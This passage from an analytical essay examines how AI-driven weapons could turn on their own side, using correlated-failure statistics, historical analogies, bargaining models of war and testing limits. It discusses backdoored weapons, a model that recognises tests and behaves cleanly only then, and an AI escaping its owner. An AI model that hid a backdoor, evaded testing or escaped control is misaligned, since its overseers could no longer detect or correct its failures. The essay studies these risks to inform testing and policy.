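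In the extreme form of correlated failure, all the drones run the same model and a single flaw turns either all of them or none. The average number that turn is still 100, but usually none do, and one time in a hundred all 10,000 do. The standard deviation of the share that turns is about 10 percentage points.

Most fleets would fall somewhere in between. For N weapons, each with a chance q of turning, the standard deviation of the share that turns is

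√( q(1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N )

where ρ is the correlation between any two weapons, from 0 if they turn independently to 1 if they always turn together. For the fleet of 10,000, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the share that turns | Independent drones that would vary as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 points | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 points | About 900 |
| 0.01 | 1 point | About 100 |
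| 0.1 | 3 points | About 10 |
| 1 | 10 points | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 makes the share of drones that have turned ten times as variable as it would be with no correlation, even though learning that one drone has turned only raises the chance that any other particular drone has turned from 1% to about 2%. A larger fleet would not help much, because the standard deviation of the share cannot fall below √(ρq(1 − q)), which is also about 1 percentage point here.

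Suppose an army would lose a war if more than 5% of its drones turned. If the drones fail independently, 5% is 40 standard deviations above the average, so a loss this way is practically impossible. It would happen 1% of the time if all the drones shared a single flaw. So q in the war forecast has to be the chance that enough weapons turn at once to lose the war, not the failure rate of one weapon. This chance can differ enormously between two fleets whose individual drones are equally reliable.

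Splitting the fleet equally between two unrelated models would reduce the chance that every drone turns from 1% to 0.01%. But with two models that could fail, the chance that at least half the drones turn would rise to almost 2%. The army in this example would be worse off, because it cannot survive even 5% of its drones turning. The split would make an army that could survive half its drones turning much safer.

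Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for a real fleet. Civilian software shows that it can be high. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide within hours. Those computers only stopped working, but an update could just as quickly spread a flaw that changes what weapons attack. Even identical software need not fail everywhere at once, though, because a flaw triggered by the sight of a certain vehicle will turn only the drones that see one.

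### War elephants

Armies used weapons that were liable to harm their own side long before software existed. In 207 BC, the Carthaginian general Hasdrubal, Hannibal's brother, placed elephants at the front of his army against the Romans at the river Metaurus in Italy. According to Livy's *The History of Rome*, the elephants' first charge threw the Roman front ranks into confusion. As the fighting grew louder, the drivers lost control, and the animals rushed about between the armies "as though they did not know to which side they belonged".

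Hasdrubal had prepared for this by giving each driver a carpenter's chisel and a mallet. If an elephant ran among its own side, its driver killed it by driving the chisel in where the head joins the neck. Livy writes that the drivers killed more elephants than the Romans did. This crude off switch needed a living driver. ACOUP's *Collections* (2019), a series of essays by the historian Bret Devereaux, explains that Roman light troops learned to aim their javelins at the drivers. They did this to make the elephants panic, but killing a driver would also have removed the person equipped to stop the elephant if it turned.

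The elephants did not decide the battle. The Roman commander Nero did, by leading troops from his idle right wing around behind his own army to attack the Carthaginians from the side and rear. In other battles, turning elephants seem to have mattered more:

- At Panormus in Sicily in 250 BC, Carthage's elephants turned on their own troops, according to Southern Cross University, and the Romans won.
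- During Hannibal's war in Italy, a Roman officer struck the leading elephant with the spike of a standard. It wheeled into the one behind and disrupted the whole attack. Plutarch, in his *Life of Marcellus*, writes that the elephants caused the greatest slaughter among the Carthaginians, who lost more than 8,000 men to Rome's 3,000.
- At Zama in 202 BC, Scipio left gaps in his lines for Hannibal's 80 elephants to run through. He then used drums and trumpets to drive them back at the Carthaginians, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Elephants in Greek & Roman Warfare*.

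Plutarch's account also describes a correlated failure, though it came from panic spreading between elephants rather than from shared software. One wounded elephant could set off the next, so the number that turned was far less predictable than if each had panicked independently.

Elephants could also win battles. About 100 of them helped Carthage crush a Roman army at Bagradas in 255 BC, and Rome had suffered similar defeats against King Pyrrhus at Heraclea and Asculum. Elephants could therefore lead to the rout of either the enemy or the army that brought them.

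Historians dispute how often war elephants turned on their own side. In *Alexander and the Elephants*, Trautmann (2025) argues that the belief that elephants endangered their own side more than the enemy was late Roman, and that later writers projected it back onto earlier wars. Alexander the Great, who supposedly despised elephants, collected about 200 of them and had them brought back to Babylon, and his generals competed to get more. Trautmann accepts that an elephant without its driver could hurt anyone nearby, but he objects that nobody had properly compared the danger to each side.

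This is a good reason to distrust any overall rate, including one based on the battles above, since Livy and Plutarch both wrote after Rome had given up war elephants. But if Livy is right about the chisels, Hasdrubal took the danger seriously enough to equip his drivers to kill their own elephants, which were among his most expensive weapons.

Trautmann writes that the Romans gave up elephants because they thought the animals endangered their own side. ACOUP puts more weight on cost and the enemy's ability to adapt. A large male ate roughly 15 to 30 times as much as a stable-fed horse, and trained infantry could defeat elephants with the javelins they already carried. By the first century BC, a Roman general's most dangerous likely opponent was another Roman general, who knew how to defeat elephants. Rome took over three states that used elephants and let the supply of elephants lapse.

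Indian kings had easier access to elephants and kept them for much longer. They also valued elephants for display, which fits ACOUP's observation that Indian states without kings seldom acquired many. A weapon can evidently stay in service for reasons that have little to do with how reliably it wins battles.

### Gas at Loos

On 25 September 1915, the British army used poison gas for the first time, at Loos in northern France. According to *The Battle of Loos, 1915*, it planned to release 140 tons of chlorine from 5,100 cylinders in its own front line. The wind was supposed to carry the gas to the German trenches, but in places it blew the gas back.

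The British suffered 2,632 gas casualties at Loos, seven of whom died. *World War I Battle Of Loos* attributes these partly to poor gas masks and to gas that lingered between the lines as the infantry advanced, so the wind was not the only cause. In the whole battle, the British had 59,247 casualties and the Germans about 26,000. Britain's own gas therefore caused at most about 4% of British casualties.

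The same gas worked well on the right flank, where the 47th (London) Division attacked, according to the Western Front Association's *From success to failure at Loos*. Cylinders along one stretch of trench shared a wind, so they tended to succeed or fail together, but the result could be quite different a few miles away. If the wind had been equally bad everywhere, British losses from gas would presumably have been much higher.

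Gas neither won nor lost the battle for the British. The Long, Long Trail's *The Battle of Loos* explains that they broke into the German positions on the first day but could not exploit this because their commanders had kept the reserves too far back. That mistake probably harmed them more than the wind did.

The British army kept using gas, but no longer as a primary weapon. By 1916 armies were firing it in shells, which made it less likely to blow back on their own troops, according to Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas* (2014). The risk fell because the shells released the gas near the enemy.

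Historians disagree about how much gas achieved after that. James Edmonds, the British official historian, thought it achieved "nothing decisive". Albert Palazzo considers it "highly effective" at countering German firepower and lowering morale, though a review from the Australian War Memorial says he may overstate his case.

No state seems to have lost a whole war because its elephants or gas turned on it, which is some evidence that armies can survive such failures. But elephants and gas supported armies made up mostly of infantry, who could fight on without them. Ukrainian commanders now attribute most casualties to drones, so a similar failure in a modern army could affect far more of its fighting power. The failure could also spread further, because a software update can reach every copy of a weapon, whereas no wind blew gas back along the whole Western Front at once.

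### Friction and the limits of automation

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, used the word friction for the many small problems that make even simple things difficult in war. For example, a messenger gets lost, rain delays a column of guns, or an officer misreads an order. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) quotes his claim that countless minor incidents combine so that an army always falls short of its goal.

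If these incidents are mostly unrelated, they tend to average out, much like independent failures in a large fleet. This ordinary friction makes armies perform worse than planned, but experienced commanders can allow for it by bringing extra supplies and leaving more time. If every weapon shares a flaw, the failures are correlated and do not average out. This adds a small chance of catastrophe, so the same allowance would usually be unnecessary and occasionally be far too small.

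Clausewitz also thought that every war was full of unique episodes, and trained software is least reliable in situations unlike its training. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) make a similar argument about AI in *Prediction and Judgment*. Machine learning makes statistical prediction easier, but its results depend on good data and on clear judgement about what to do with the predictions, and war may provide neither. They therefore expect wars fought with AI to involve much uncertainty and disagreement within armed forces, and they think relying on AI will make people more important.

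Lindsay adds that enemies will deliberately make this worse by corrupting data and moving the fight into situations the software wasn't trained for. He cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas argued that software for aiming weapons has to make assumptions about enemy weapons, and that if the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle, the software will probably contain "subtle but fatal errors". Programmers often fixed military software in the field, but they would have no chance to do so in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

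A surprise move by the enemy could affect every copy of the same software on the same day, so weapons that seemed to fail independently in peacetime trials could fail together in war. The trials would then underestimate ρ. Parnas was writing about a system that might fail to stop missiles, and neither he nor Goldfarb and Lindsay were concerned with weapons that turn on their own side.

Part of Lindsay's argument makes turning seem less dangerous. He thinks armies of fully autonomous robots may be impossible because software has such severe problems with wartime data and strategic judgement. He also expects automated systems to need many people to maintain and correct them, and those people might be able to contain a weapon that turned. But he based these expectations partly on the view that AI automated only prediction and left judgement to humans. That view is a weaker reason to expect people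 to stay involved than it was in 2023, because AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. This change does less to weaken his point that enemies seek out the unexpected.

### Whether better sensing makes war more predictable

The opposite view is that intelligent weapons will make wars easier to forecast. An army with thousands of sensors should know more about where the enemy is, and software that compares possible attacks should choose bad ones less often. The stronger side would then lose less of its advantage through ignorance or bad luck.

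Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer offer some support for this in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, where they describe how American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein within three weeks in 2003, using precision weapons, networked operations and almost instant communications. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during those weeks, but this did not change the outcome. However, Regens and colleagues also review the past century of warfare and find that new technology has more often caused temporary disruption than lasting strategic change. They think people tend to underestimate how well an enemy can recover given time.

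The earlier calculation is compatible with this view. Suppose better sensing raises A's chance of winning from 80% to 95% if all weapons stay loyal, but the software also gives each force an independent 10% chance of turning. A then wins about 86% of wars, so the outcome is more predictable than it was without the new technology. With these numbers, the technology makes wars more predictable as long as the chance of turning is below about 17%, where the two effects cancel out.

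As A gets better at finding and predicting the enemy, a larger share of its remaining risk comes from its own weapons. A fails to win 14% of these wars, and its own force has turned in 10 of those 14 percentage points. Before the improvement in sensing, with the same chance of turning, A failed to win 26% of wars, and its own force had turned in 10 of those 26 points.

Better sensing could reduce that risk too, by helping weapons recognise friendly forces. It would do much less about a backdoor or an unintended aim, since a weapon with either could correctly identify its own side and still attack it. Armies may use the same software to forecast the war and to fight it. If that software has turned, it could give a wrong forecast with high confidence, and more sensor data would not help commanders who see the data only through the software's reports.

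## Whether the risk makes war more or less likely

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that they sometimes fight anyway mainly because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they cannot always commit to keeping a bargain. Weapons that might turn against their own side make both problems worse, but they also make war less attractive, which should favour peace.

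### How a shared risk favours peace

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, such as a territory, and can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability w, both get nothing with probability t (a joint loss), and B wins all of it otherwise. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b.

A expects w − a from a war, so it will accept any share of at least that much. B expects 1 − w − t − b, so it will let A have up to w + t + b. The settlements between these limits make up the bargaining range, which is a + b + t wide.

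If A's chance of winning (w) is 0.5, the chance of joint loss (t) is 0.1 and each side's cost of war is 0.1, A accepts any share from 0.4 upwards and B concedes up to 0.7. If B instead won the wars that would have ended in joint loss, it would concede only 0.6. A risk that both sides recognise therefore widens the range of settlements acceptable to both from 0.2 to 0.3. In the simplest version of the model, any such range is enough for peace, so the extra width mainly helps when negotiators misjudge each other.

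The range widens further if joint loss is worse than an ordinary defeat. Suppose a joint loss also destroys something worth 1 to each side, perhaps because the turned weapons keep attacking their cities. A then accepts 0.3 or more, and B concedes up to 0.8.

Most of this effect depends on the two forces turning together. Take a stronger side A that would win 80% of wars if no weapons could turn, with costs of 0.1 each as before:

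| Chance that each force turns | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 10%, independently | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 10%, together | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 30%, independently | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 30%, together | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

If each force independently has a 10% chance of turning against its own side, the bargaining range hardly widens. It mostly shifts towards B, which helps B in negotiations but does little to prevent war.

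Intelligent weapons also narrow the range, because they spare soldiers and so lower each side's cost of war, a and b. If they halved each cost from 0.1 to 0.05, the range would narrow by 0.1, as much as a 10% chance of joint loss widens it. Leaders would probably give the saved lives more weight, because they would see them in every battle but might see no sign of a joint loss until it happened.

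### When each side trusts only its own weapons

Now suppose each side trusts its own weapons and expects the enemy's to fail. A puts its chance of winning at 0.75, so it demands a share of at least 0.65. B puts A's chance of winning at 0.25 and the chance that both lose at 0.05, so it will concede a share of at most 0.40. No division satisfies both, so each would rather fight.

In general, no settlement exists if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + a + b. Here they add up to 0.75 + 0.70 = 1.45, which is above the limit of 1.2. Political scientists call this mutual optimism.

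This can happen even when each government is right about its enemy. Suppose the armies are equally strong, and each force has a 50% chance of turning, independently of the other. Each government estimates the enemy's chance correctly but believes its own weapons cannot turn. It then expects to win 75% of the time, because it would win the half of wars in which the enemy's weapons turn and half of the rest. In fact, each side would win only 37.5% of wars, and both would lose in 25%. If both knew this, they could agree on any share for A between 0.275 and 0.725.

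A settlement would become possible if each side doubted its own weapons slightly more. If each saw a 20% chance that its weapons would turn against it, each would expect to win 60% of the time, which is just low enough for a settlement.

Governments have often lacked this kind of doubt. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who surveyed America's major wars since 1861 in *Military History for the Modern Strategist* (2023), has warned that leaders tend to expect wars to be easier than they turn out to be. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, part of a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives examples of similar overconfidence about weapons. In 1966 the US Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile defence. Its successor opened one site, in 1975, which closed within months. The US Navy spent about $500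 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun that officials had called revolutionary, and cancelled it in 2021.

The main harm from those programmes was wasted money, because the Navy could see that the rail gun's barrel wore out. The owner of a weapon that passes its trials and turns on its own side only in war would have no such warning. Lin also points out that advanced weapons appeal to governments partly because they seem to offer short wars with few casualties. A government that believes this will underestimate the costs of war as well as overestimate its chance of winning, and both errors narrow the bargaining range.

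Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the same roundtable, expects confidence in AI to change over time. People often think a new technology works better than it does, and so check it less. Later they may trust it less than it deserves. If so, mutual optimism should be most dangerous in the first years after armies field a new kind of weapon, which is also when a race gives them the least time for testing. But Horowitz describes a general pattern in how people adopt technology, and few armies have yet gone through all of it with AI.

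### Why loyalty is harder to prove than numbers

Governments can correct some kinds of optimism by observing a rival's forces. They can count missile silos and warships by satellite, and a parade or a test launch shows them that a weapon exists and works. None of this shows whether a drone swarm would turn against its own side in a war. Two drones can look and fly the same but run different software. Even a rival allowed to inspect the software could miss a backdoor, just as the owner could.

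The owner of a trained weapon may sincerely say that it is reliable and be wrong, so honesty alone would not correct the estimates. This differs from the usual kind of private information, in which a general who hides a weakness knows about it and could in principle reveal it to avoid a war.

Sometimes the enemy knows more about a weapon's weaknesses than its owner does. Suppose A and B seem equally strong, but B has planted a backdoor in A's weapons that lowers A's true chance of winning to 0.25. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the disputed stake, A demands at least 0.4 of it and B concedes at most 0.35, so they can't reach a settlement. B could persuade A to settle by revealing the backdoor, but A would then remove it and B would lose its advantage, so B has to keep it secret.

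An owner who finds a flaw has strong reasons to keep quiet about it. Suppose A and B are equally matched, and the bargaining range gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the territory. If A then admits that its force has a 30% chance of turning against it, while B's has none, A's chance of winning falls to 35% and the range drops to 0.25–0.45. The admission may also help B's engineers find a way to trigger the flaw, and give B's generals a reason to attack before A repairs it.

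Admitting a flaw weakens a government's bargaining position less when the other side shares it. If both armies use the same freely downloadable model, and it has a 30% chance of turning both forces against their own sides at once, the bargaining range becomes 0.25–0.75. Its middle stays at 0.5, so neither side loses bargaining power by mentioning the problem. A government might still stay silent if it hoped to fix its own copies first.

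### The objection that optimists should learn from each other

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational governments should not go to war just because both are optimistic about winning. If war requires both sides to choose to fight, each can see that the other is willing, which is evidence about the other's strength. Economists make a similar argument that two careful traders shouldn't bet against each other on private tips, because each should wonder what the other knows.

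For example, suppose that each army privately tests its swarm, that half of all swarms are sound, and that the tests are accurate. A sound swarm beats a flawed one 90% of the time, and evenly matched swarms each win half the time. An army whose swarm passes expects to win 70% of the time (half of 50% plus half of 90%). If fighting subtracts 0.1 from the value of war to each army, this army expects 0.6 from war and rejects an equal division, which is worth 0.5. An army whose swarm fails expects to win only 30% of the time and would accept an equal division. So if both armies reject one, each can infer that the other's swarm also passed. Each then puts its own chance of winning at 50%, which makes an equal division better than war.

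Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that this result depends on how the model lets governments bargain. Fey and Ramsay assume that either side can secure peace alone at the last moment by choosing a settlement that is already available. In many other bargaining models, peace requires one side to accept the other's offer. A government may then offer too little because it doesn't know how strong its opponent is, and fight when the opponent refuses.

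Intelligent weapons give another reason to doubt that optimists would correct each other. In the example, each army interprets its tests correctly and knows that the other does too. But if A trusts its swarm because programme managers have buried the bad results, it may think B is willing to fight because B wrongly trusts its own swarm. A would then learn nothing about its own swarm from B's confidence.

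Still, the objection is right that two high estimates of victory are not enough to explain a war. Something must also stop each government from learning from the other's behaviour. A government that finds a weaker rival strangely willing to fight should at least ask whether that rival knows something about its weapons.

### Attacking before the balance changes

Even governments that agree on their odds of winning may fight if those odds are about to change. Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's account to a period when AI automates research and military technology advances very quickly. A state about to build an overwhelming weapon might prefer to promise restraint in exchange for peace, but once it had the weapon, nobody could punish it for breaking that promise. Its rival might therefore conclude that it had to attack before the weapon was ready.

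Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance once B's new system is ready. The whole territory is worth 1, the winner keeps it permanently, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A. If A waits, B can let A have the whole territory until the system is ready, but will concede at most 0.3 afterwards. If holding the territory until then accounts for a tenth of its total value, the best peaceful outcome for A is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. A attacks, although both sides would be better off if B could commit to conceding more later.

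A chance that B's system will turn can make A more or less willing to attack, depending on whom the system would harm. If it would harm only B, A has a reason to wait. With a 30% chance that B's weapons turn on B in a war, A's chance of winning later rises from 20% to 44%. The best peaceful outcome is then worth about 0.59, so A does not attack. In this example, waiting is better whenever the chance of turning is above about 18%.

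The risk makes war more likely if B's system might escape its owner and destroy what both sides value even without a war. With a 30% chance of that, waiting is worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.29 to A, compared with 0.5 for attacking. A drone swarm that might bomb its own airfields mainly endangers its owner, but a superintelligence that might overpower every government gives its owner's rivals a strong motive for preventive war. A cyber agent that copies itself across borders falls between the two.

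The leader can also have reasons to attack. Cotton-Barratt notes that if new technology favours attackers, a state that is clearly ahead may strike to prevent a laggard from developing anything dangerous. He suggests that, from a distant view, one might expect AI to be as likely to reduce the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to increase it tenfold. The average of those two possibilities is about five times the present risk, so uncertainty about whether AI will raise or lower the risk is not reassuring.

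A government might also attack because it expects to lose trust in its own weapons. It might suspect that an enemy is close to breaking into them, or fear the next update from a supplier it depends on. Suppose equal armies fight with costs of 0.1, A's weapons are 95% likely to stay loyal now, and B's are certain to. Using the same time weights, A would attack only if it expected that 95% to fall below about 41%. Even then, it might do better to ground and repair the weapons. This motive for war therefore seems fairly weak, except for an army that cannot fight without its machines or thinks it has only hours before the enemy triggers a flaw.

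### Nuclear weapons and confidence in retaliation

Nuclear states have a particular reason to fear a sudden change in the military balance. Each relies on being able to launch a second strike, which requires enough of its weapons to survive an attack. Horowitz describes how drones and AI analysis could help an attacker track mobile missile launchers, and how sensors could help it track submarines. A state that expected to lose its missiles this way might launch them first.

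*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China has about 620 warheads, and forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine.

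The risk that weapons turn against their own side should make a first strike less tempting. An attacker has to destroy almost every enemy missile at once, so it cannot tolerate much unreliability. If a strike would succeed 90% of the time with weapons that never turn, a 10% chance that they do turn lowers the success rate to 81% and almost doubles the chance of nuclear retaliation, from 10% to 19%.

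An attacker may hold back for fear that its weapons will turn on it, but this reassures the target only if the target knows about that fear. A careful planner in Beijing would have to assume that American weapons work, so China has much the same reason to add missiles or shorten its response time whether or not those weapons are reliable.

Horowitz argues that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as letting it make launch decisions, the more confident they are in their second strike. If he is right, the fears in the Chinese studies are a warning sign, especially since China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. But he also notes that China, the United States, Britain and France have all said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions.

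In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz also explains why the alarm may be exaggerated. Armed forces want systems that work, and American officials are reluctant to put AI they cannot fully test into critical systems. Leaders also dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. These are good reasons to doubt that a secure nuclear power would automate a launch. Horowitz acknowledges that they apply less to a state that fears losing its leaders and missiles within minutes. They also have little bearing on cheaper weapons, which governments are already allowed to test much less carefully.

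### Accidents at machine speed

A war could also begin without any government deciding that fighting was better than settling. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system gave a false alarm of an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be a malfunction and reported it as one. Horowitz points out that if armed forces trusted an AI warning system completely, they might have fewer officers on watch, or officers less willing to doubt the machine.

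He also worries about the speed of non-nuclear fighting. Leaders under time pressure tend to make quick, intuitive judgements. A government that fears losing within hours may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing before enemy missiles arrive, or let commanders fire without asking permission. A turned weapon would be most likely to cause a nuclear war if it struck during a crisis in which governments had already taken these steps.

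The number of encounters matters as well as their speed. Suppose two rivals' armed drones meet 1,000 times a year, and each meeting has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unintended shot. The chance of at least one such shot is about 10% a year, or about 63% if cheaper drones increase the number of meetings to 10,000. Most of these shots would not start a war, particularly if they hit only machines, but someone would have to decide how to respond to each one.

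If a weapon turns on its own side, its owner will probably suspect the enemy. When a country's drones bomb its own headquarters during a crisis, the wreckage will look much the same whatever the cause. Officials who trust their own software will find it easiest to believe that the enemy took control of the drones, which is the only explanation that would justify retaliation.

Even between allies, it was unclear at first who or what had shot down the three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. Two enemies would know less about each other and have more reason to suspect a lie.

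### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

According to CNN, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

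The military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped produce it. They called off the operation after determining that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

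One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate this and another reported AI failure. The senators' statement did not independently establish what had happened.

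The chatbot gave its own side wrong information about a foreign ship, but no weapon turned against that side, and people made every decision that followed. The case shows how an error can gain authority as it moves through an organisation. The chatbot's guess was easiest to question when the analyst first read it. Once it was in the usual format, the officers planning the interception had little reason to treat it differently from any other report.

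"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement, and a boarding might not have led to one. In 1993 American intelligence, without using AI, wrongly claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. China eventually agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found none. The error caused a bitter diplomatic dispute but no war. However, the two governments had weeks to resolve it, and no boarding party was about to land on the ship in the middle of a war.

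More reports of this kind may follow because more people are using the tools. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes officials' complaints that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. As a hypothetical example, if ten reports a year contained an equally serious error and checks caught each one 95% of the time, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one got through. To catch them all, the officials who stopped the interception would have to be just as careful every time.

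### How people respond to unreliable AI in experiments

The bargaining model implies that leaders who know a weapon is unreliable should be more cautious. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested something close to this with 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan, where a carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels, and had to recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they told a team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew was well or poorly trained.

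Neither factor had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. In the next move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had killed or injured Chinese militia members. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and this difference did affect their choices. The experts apparently paid more attention to China's intentions than to how well their own weapon worked.

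This is some evidence against the idea that a known risk will keep the peace, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If about 24 teams received each description of the weapon's accuracy, the share choosing a given action would have to differ between groups by almost 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. A failure also threatened Chinese boats rather than the American carrier, and players might have cared more about accuracy if it could have sunk their own ship.

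Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate the teams. With GPT-3.5, the simulated teams chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number of such matches fell to 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. As with the experts, information about the weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on any model's choices. Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, also made no significant difference. These models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would advise. But they suggest that an army should not assume an AI adviser will take a weapon's reliability into account where human experts did not.

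Some leaders might even want their weapons to seem out of control to a rival. A threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but leaders cannot back down if a machine launches the weapons automatically. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible by surveying British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. The researchers randomly varied whether the warning mentioned nuclear weapons explicitly and whether an automated system would launch them.

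Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. All three samples gave some evidence, though not consistently, that automation made a threat stronger still. If governments notice this, they have a reason to advertise a lack of control, which is the opposite of what would keep the peace under the bargaining model. Automated threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they made the public more willing to spend on the armed forces and less willing to support nuclear disarmament than vague threats did.

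The public also thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use than threats carried out by people, but the Members of Parliament did not. A government that relied on the danger of its own weapons to deter a rival might therefore frighten the rival's voters more than the politicians who decide whether to fight.

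## Testing, design limits and agreements that lower the risk

A government can make its weapons less likely to turn on it, or less harmful if they do, by testing them longer, limiting what they can do, requiring a person to approve each strike, or agreeing on restraints with its rivals. All of these help more against some causes than others, and most put its forces at a disadvantage in battle. A longer trial, for example, will find ordinary mistakes but probably not a hidden backdoor, and the army has to fight without the weapon until it ends.

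### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon attacks its own side in a fraction p of engagements. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a weapon passes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

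Testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is under 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand trials would be too few, because a weapon with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of passing them all. If the weapon fails once during testing, the testers need about 47,000 trials in total. Patriot and its crews in 2003 may have been wrong in fewer than one in a million sightings of friendly aircraft, and showing a rate that low would take three million trials.

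If each trial destroys a $500 drone, 30,000 trials cost $15 million, which most armies could afford. With a $1 million missile they would cost $30 billion, so the testers would have to rely on simulation. Simulated trials are cheap, but testers learn less from them when the simulated vehicles, weather and enemy are less realistic. The trials also have to differ from one another, because flying past the same ten trucks 30,000 times is closer to ten trials than to 30,000.

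An army that replaces its model every 30 days would need to run 1,000 trials a day to finish testing one version before the next arrives.

### What clean trials miss

The rule of three holds only if the war resembles the trials. Suppose 98% of a weapon's encounters do, and it attacks its own side in 1 in 10,000 of those. In the other 2%, the enemy does something new and the failure rate is 1 in 100. The overall rate is then about 3 in 10,000, and two-thirds of the failures come from situations that nobody tested. Fixing every fault that the trials could reveal would only lower the rate to 2 in 10,000. An enemy that notices which tricks work will use them more often. If half of all encounters involved such a trick, the weapon would attack its own side in about 1 in 200 encounters.

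Even a long series of clean trials can miss a backdoor, because only the enemy may know the signal that triggers it. Clean trials also prove little about a system that can tell when it is being tested, as some Volkswagen diesel cars could. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had programmed them to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. The cars passed their official tests, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during road driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, whereas a misaligned model would have to develop it in training. The remedy would still be similar, which is to test the weapon in conditions it cannot distinguish from real use. An army could replay recordings of past missions,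 or secretly disarm some weapons before what looks like an ordinary operation.

Testers can also have a separate team try to make the weapon fail. This imitates an enemy better than random trials do, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, because the team deliberately looks for the worst cases.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already requires some testing and design limits. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) is partly meant to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The Congressional Research Service lists the directive's main requirements. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. If machine learning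 or anything else changes how the system operates, it must be tested again.

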